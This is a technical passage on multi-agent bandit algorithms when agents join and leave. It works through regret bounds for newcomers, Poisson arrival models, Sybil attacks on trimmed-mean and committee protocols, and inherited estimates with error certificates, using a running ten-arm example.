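A newcomer knows nothing about the arms and has to explore them all unless someone shares earlier results. A departing agent may take information that the others need. DPE2's followers might not even notice that their only explorer had left, because an honest leader also eventually stops sending messages. If agents divide the arms among themselves, the group may lose track of the best arm when the agents responsible for it leave. A limit such as "at most three of the 20 agents lie" doesn't cover whoever is in the group 100,000 rounds later.

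Some work on changing groups concerns players who get no reward when they choose the same arm, so they try to avoid each other instead of pooling results. *Multi-Player Bandits* (2015) gave such players an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the length of the run, even though they enter and leave without communicating. In *Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let players detect each other's departures and proved a regret bound of order √(T log T) + log T / Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between the means of any two arms. In the running example, nine arms have the same mean, so Δ is zero and the bound would be infinite.

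Xu (2026), in *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems*, points out that most earlier work draws the active agents from a fixed pool. Regret then cannot exceed that of the whole pool, however often agents come and go. Without such a pool, the number of learners can keep growing throughout the run.

### Ten newcomers in the running example

Suppose ten honest newcomers join the original 20 agents halfway through the run, and each arm has the same mean reward for everyone. If each newcomer runs UCB1 alone for the remaining 500,000 rounds, its regret is at most about 9,450. If the newcomers instead receive the group's totals and pool their rewards with the others from then on, the group acts as one learner making 25 million pulls instead of 20 million. The regret bound for a perfectly pooled group rises only from about 12,110 to 12,270.

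| What the ten newcomers do | Regret they add to the group |
|---|---|
| Inherit correct totals and pool their rewards | about 160 (increase in the bound) |
| Learn alone | at most 94,500 |
| Inherit a false record, then learn alone | about 500,000 |

The inherited record contains only a reward total and a pull count for each arm. The newcomers must keep it separate from their own results. If all ten newcomers reported the inherited totals as their own, the group would count its 10 million pulls as 110 million, and everyone's uncertainty bonus would become far too small.

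The last row shows what a liar can do by answering a newcomer's request. Suppose it says that 140 pulls of the 0.6 arm all gave a reward of 0, but reports the other nine arms correctly, with large pull counts. If the newcomer treats this as its own data, the 0.6 arm's bonus stays below 0.5 for the rest of the run, so the newcomer never tries that arm and loses 0.1 of reward in each of its 500,000 rounds.

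Giving inherited data less weight would limit the damage, but it would also remove most of the benefit. A newcomer running UCB1 needs evidence from about 2,500 pulls before it largely stops exploring an inferior arm with a gap of 0.1. If it counts any inherited record as at most 100 pulls, the false record above can't permanently keep it from finding the best arm, but a true record reduces its exploration of the inferior arm by only about 4%.

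### Random arrivals and departures

Xu and Klabjan (2026) studied groups with no upper limit on their size. Arrivals and departures in each round follow Poisson distributions, which describe random counts with a constant average rate. If M is the number of active agents, A the number of arrivals and D the number of departures, then

M(t) = max{M(t−1) + A(t) − D(t), 0}.

Ten arrivals per million rounds correspond to an arrival rate λ of 0.00001. In this model, the departure rate doesn't depend on how many agents are present, so a small group can easily die out. If 20 agents start and the arrival and departure rates are both 0.1 per round, there is about a two in three chance that the group will be empty at some point in the first 10,000 rounds. The next agent to join then has nobody to ask, unless a blockchain or some other record has preserved the results.

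Existing agents pool their information, and newcomers receive the group's combined reward estimates when they join. As Xu notes, this requires that each arm has the same reward distribution for every agent and that all agents can communicate with one another. A newcomer can then use any agent's results as if they were its own.

The upper bound on group regret is of order

max{M₀, log T, log² T / M₀},

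where M₀ is the initial number of agents and the last term applies only if agents arrive. The naive bound is of order (M₀ + T) log T. At a constant arrival rate, the number of newcomers grows in proportion to T, and each would add log T to the regret if it learned alone. For a million rounds, with constants omitted, the naive bound is about 13.8 million. The new bound depends on the initial size of the group:

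| Initial agents, M₀ | log T | log² T / M₀ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.8 | 95 | 95 |
| 5 | 13.8 | 38 | 38 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 9.5 | 20 |
| 200 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 200 |

The arrival term matters only if M₀ is below log T, which is 14 agents here. Presumably a small group takes longer to gather evidence, so agents that join early receive less of it.

Xu and Klabjan prove lower bounds of order log T and order M₀ for every consistent algorithm, meaning one whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem. This excludes rules that always pull one arm and happen to be right. With at least log T initial agents, the upper bound therefore has the best possible order. The tighter lower bounds, of order log T + M₀ or log² T, hold only for a subset of algorithms that includes theirs. The log² T bound can apply only when M₀ stays fixed as T grows, because otherwise it would exceed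 the upper bound. An algorithm outside this subset might do better for small groups with arrivals.

### One attacker with many accounts

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many agents. Permissionless blockchains, which anyone can join, are an obvious target, and so is any bandit protocol that counts agents.

An attacker may need only a few extra accounts to defeat the trimmed-mean algorithm. With 17 honest agents and three liars, each honest agent discards the three highest and three lowest reports about each arm. Suppose one liar opens two more accounts, and all five dishonest accounts report 0 for the best arm and 1 for the others. Trimming then leaves two false reports about each arm. After enough pulls, an honest agent estimates the 0.6 arm at 0.525 and the 0.5 arms at 0.563, so it settles on an inferior arm.

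Committees are also vulnerable to liars who open extra accounts. The chance of a Byzantine majority among five validators was 0.9% with three liars in a group of 20. If the liars open 14 more accounts, they match the 17 honest agents in number, and the chance rises to 50%.

Recommendation protocols limit the harm better, although an attacker can escape any block by opening a new account. At worst, honest agents do about as well as if each learned alone with the same exploration bonus, as long as recommendations of the best arm can still reach them.

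Xu and Klabjan extend their open model to permissionless blockchains. Agents are honest if they comply with the mechanism and malicious otherwise, and malicious agents may disrupt the honest ones. The paper's upper bound contains no term for the number of malicious agents or false accounts, so it must rely on some limit on the attackers' influence that the learning rule cannot provide by itself.

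Suppose an attacker opens 20 accounts that behave exactly as 20 honest agents would if arm 2 were the best, while the 20 real agents report that arm 1 is the best. The two groups are the same size and their records are equally plausible, so a newcomer has to test both arms itself. If it joins halfway through the run, UCB1 limits its regret from this test to about 1,050. With 180 false accounts, the attacker could support all nine inferior arms in the same way, and the newcomer would have to test every arm, with regret of up to 9,450. Later newcomers have the same problem, because they can't tell which earlier newcomers were honest. With a steady stream of arrivals, group regret then grows at least in proportion to T.

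No protocol can therefore achieve a bound of order log² T if false accounts make up half the group and only the reports distinguish them from honest agents. The honest majority has to come from an assumption or from something outside the learning algorithm, such as a cost for each account or Algorand's weighting by account balance. Under Algorand's weighting, the security assumption concerns the share of money that liars hold, and a bandit protocol would also have to weight reports by account balance instead of counting each account equally.

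### Newcomers who change which arm is best

If rewards differ between agents, the best arm for the group can change when agents join or leave. Xu gives the example of a chain of shops, where a product's return rate may differ between large and small cities. Opening or closing branches can change which product is best for the chain as a whole, even if nothing changes at any individual branch.

Suppose that the 20 original agents have a mean reward of 0.6 from arm 1 and 0.5 from arm 2, and ten newcomers prefer arm 2:

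| Mean reward | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each original agent | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Each newcomer | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average over all 30 | 0.500 | 0.533 |

Global dynamic regret compares the group's choices in each round with the arm that has the highest reward averaged over the agents active in that round. Before the newcomers arrive, pulling arm 1 adds no regret. After they arrive, the 30 agents together add 1 unit of regret in every round in which they all pull arm 1. Pulling arm 2 adds none while the newcomers are present, even though the original agents earn less from it than from arm 1. If the newcomers leave, arm 1 becomes the best again.

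The pre-training error P of a newcomer is the largest difference, over all arms, between its estimate on entry and its own true mean reward. If these newcomers copy the original agents' estimates of 0.6 and 0.5, they are wrong by 0.3 on arm 1 and 0.1 on arm 2, so P is 0.3. Estimates that are perfectly accurate for the original agents can therefore be a poor starting point for a newcomer.

Xu's algorithm therefore requires each inherited estimate to come with a certificate, an upper limit on its error. A new shop might get one if the group has learned how returns depend on city size, or if the shop belongs to a known cluster of similar branches. Otherwise it joins with an estimate of 0 for every arm and the maximum certificate of 1. In each round, the active agents add up their estimates and uncertainties for each arm, and all pull the arm with the highest total.

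### The cost of an inaccurate start

The main bound on regret is of order

M₀ log T + Σ P,

where the sum runs over all newcomers. It assumes complete communication, so every active agent can exchange messages with every other. With constants omitted, the original agents contribute 276 in the example and the ten newcomers only 3. Even if the newcomers knew nothing, they would contribute at most 10.

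These figures are so low because the theorem counts each newcomer's error only in the round when the newcomer arrives. It assumes that the remaining uncertainty about the chosen arms, added up over the whole run, is at most a constant times M₀ log T. Ordinary confidence intervals do not satisfy this condition because they shrink as 1/√n after n pulls. With UCB1's bonus, one agent's uncertainty adds up to about 10,000 over a million pulls, and the total grows roughly as √T. Shrinking the intervals faster would break the theorem's other condition, that they always contain the true values. UCB1's proof avoids the problem because pulling the best arm adds no regret, however wide its interval, and a similar argument might repair the theorem's proof.

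The update rule, as Xu's text describes it, also needs a correction. A newcomer's first reward from an arm replaces its inherited estimate, but the certificate stays just as tight. An agent that enters with an estimate of 0.59, certified to within 0.01, could hold an estimate of 0 after one pull and still certify it to within 0.01. The agent should keep the inherited estimate until its own data are more precise, which would take about 276,000 pulls with UCB1's bonus.

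Some dependence on P is unavoidable. Xu's lower bound uses cases in which each newcomer's rewards determine which of two arms is best. If the group chooses before it has seen any of those rewards, it risks a loss of order P. Regret can therefore grow in proportion to T if a newcomer that knows nothing joins in every round.

Arrivals matter less once the group is large. If nobody leaves, newcomers cannot change the best arm in a given round when their share of the enlarged group is less than half the current gap. For example, one newcomer joining 20 agents makes up about 0.048 of the group, just below the limit of 0.05 for a gap of 0.1. If newcomers all come from the same population, Xu shows that the best arm eventually becomes stable, so the group can identify it and stop exploring.

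In the running example, with ten arms and a gap of 0.1, the formula requires about 17,000 agents for 99% confidence that later arrivals will not change the best arm. At one arrival per round, the group has enough data to identify the current best arm after about 330 rounds, but that arm becomes stable only after about 17,000 rounds. The resulting bound on group regret is about 147 million. Xu presents this as the sharper result, but the entry errors in such a run add up to at most about a million. With constants omitted, the stable-arm bound falls below the maximum entry-error term only after about 230 million rounds.

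These guarantees also assume that newcomers are honest and have valid certificates. If three false accounts join the original 20 agents and each report mean rewards of 0 from arm 1 and 1 from arm 2, the totals become 12 for arm 1 and 13 for arm 2. The group switches to arm 2, and each honest agent loses 0.1 per round. As in a fixed group with differing rewards, the honest agents can't tell such reports from true ones.
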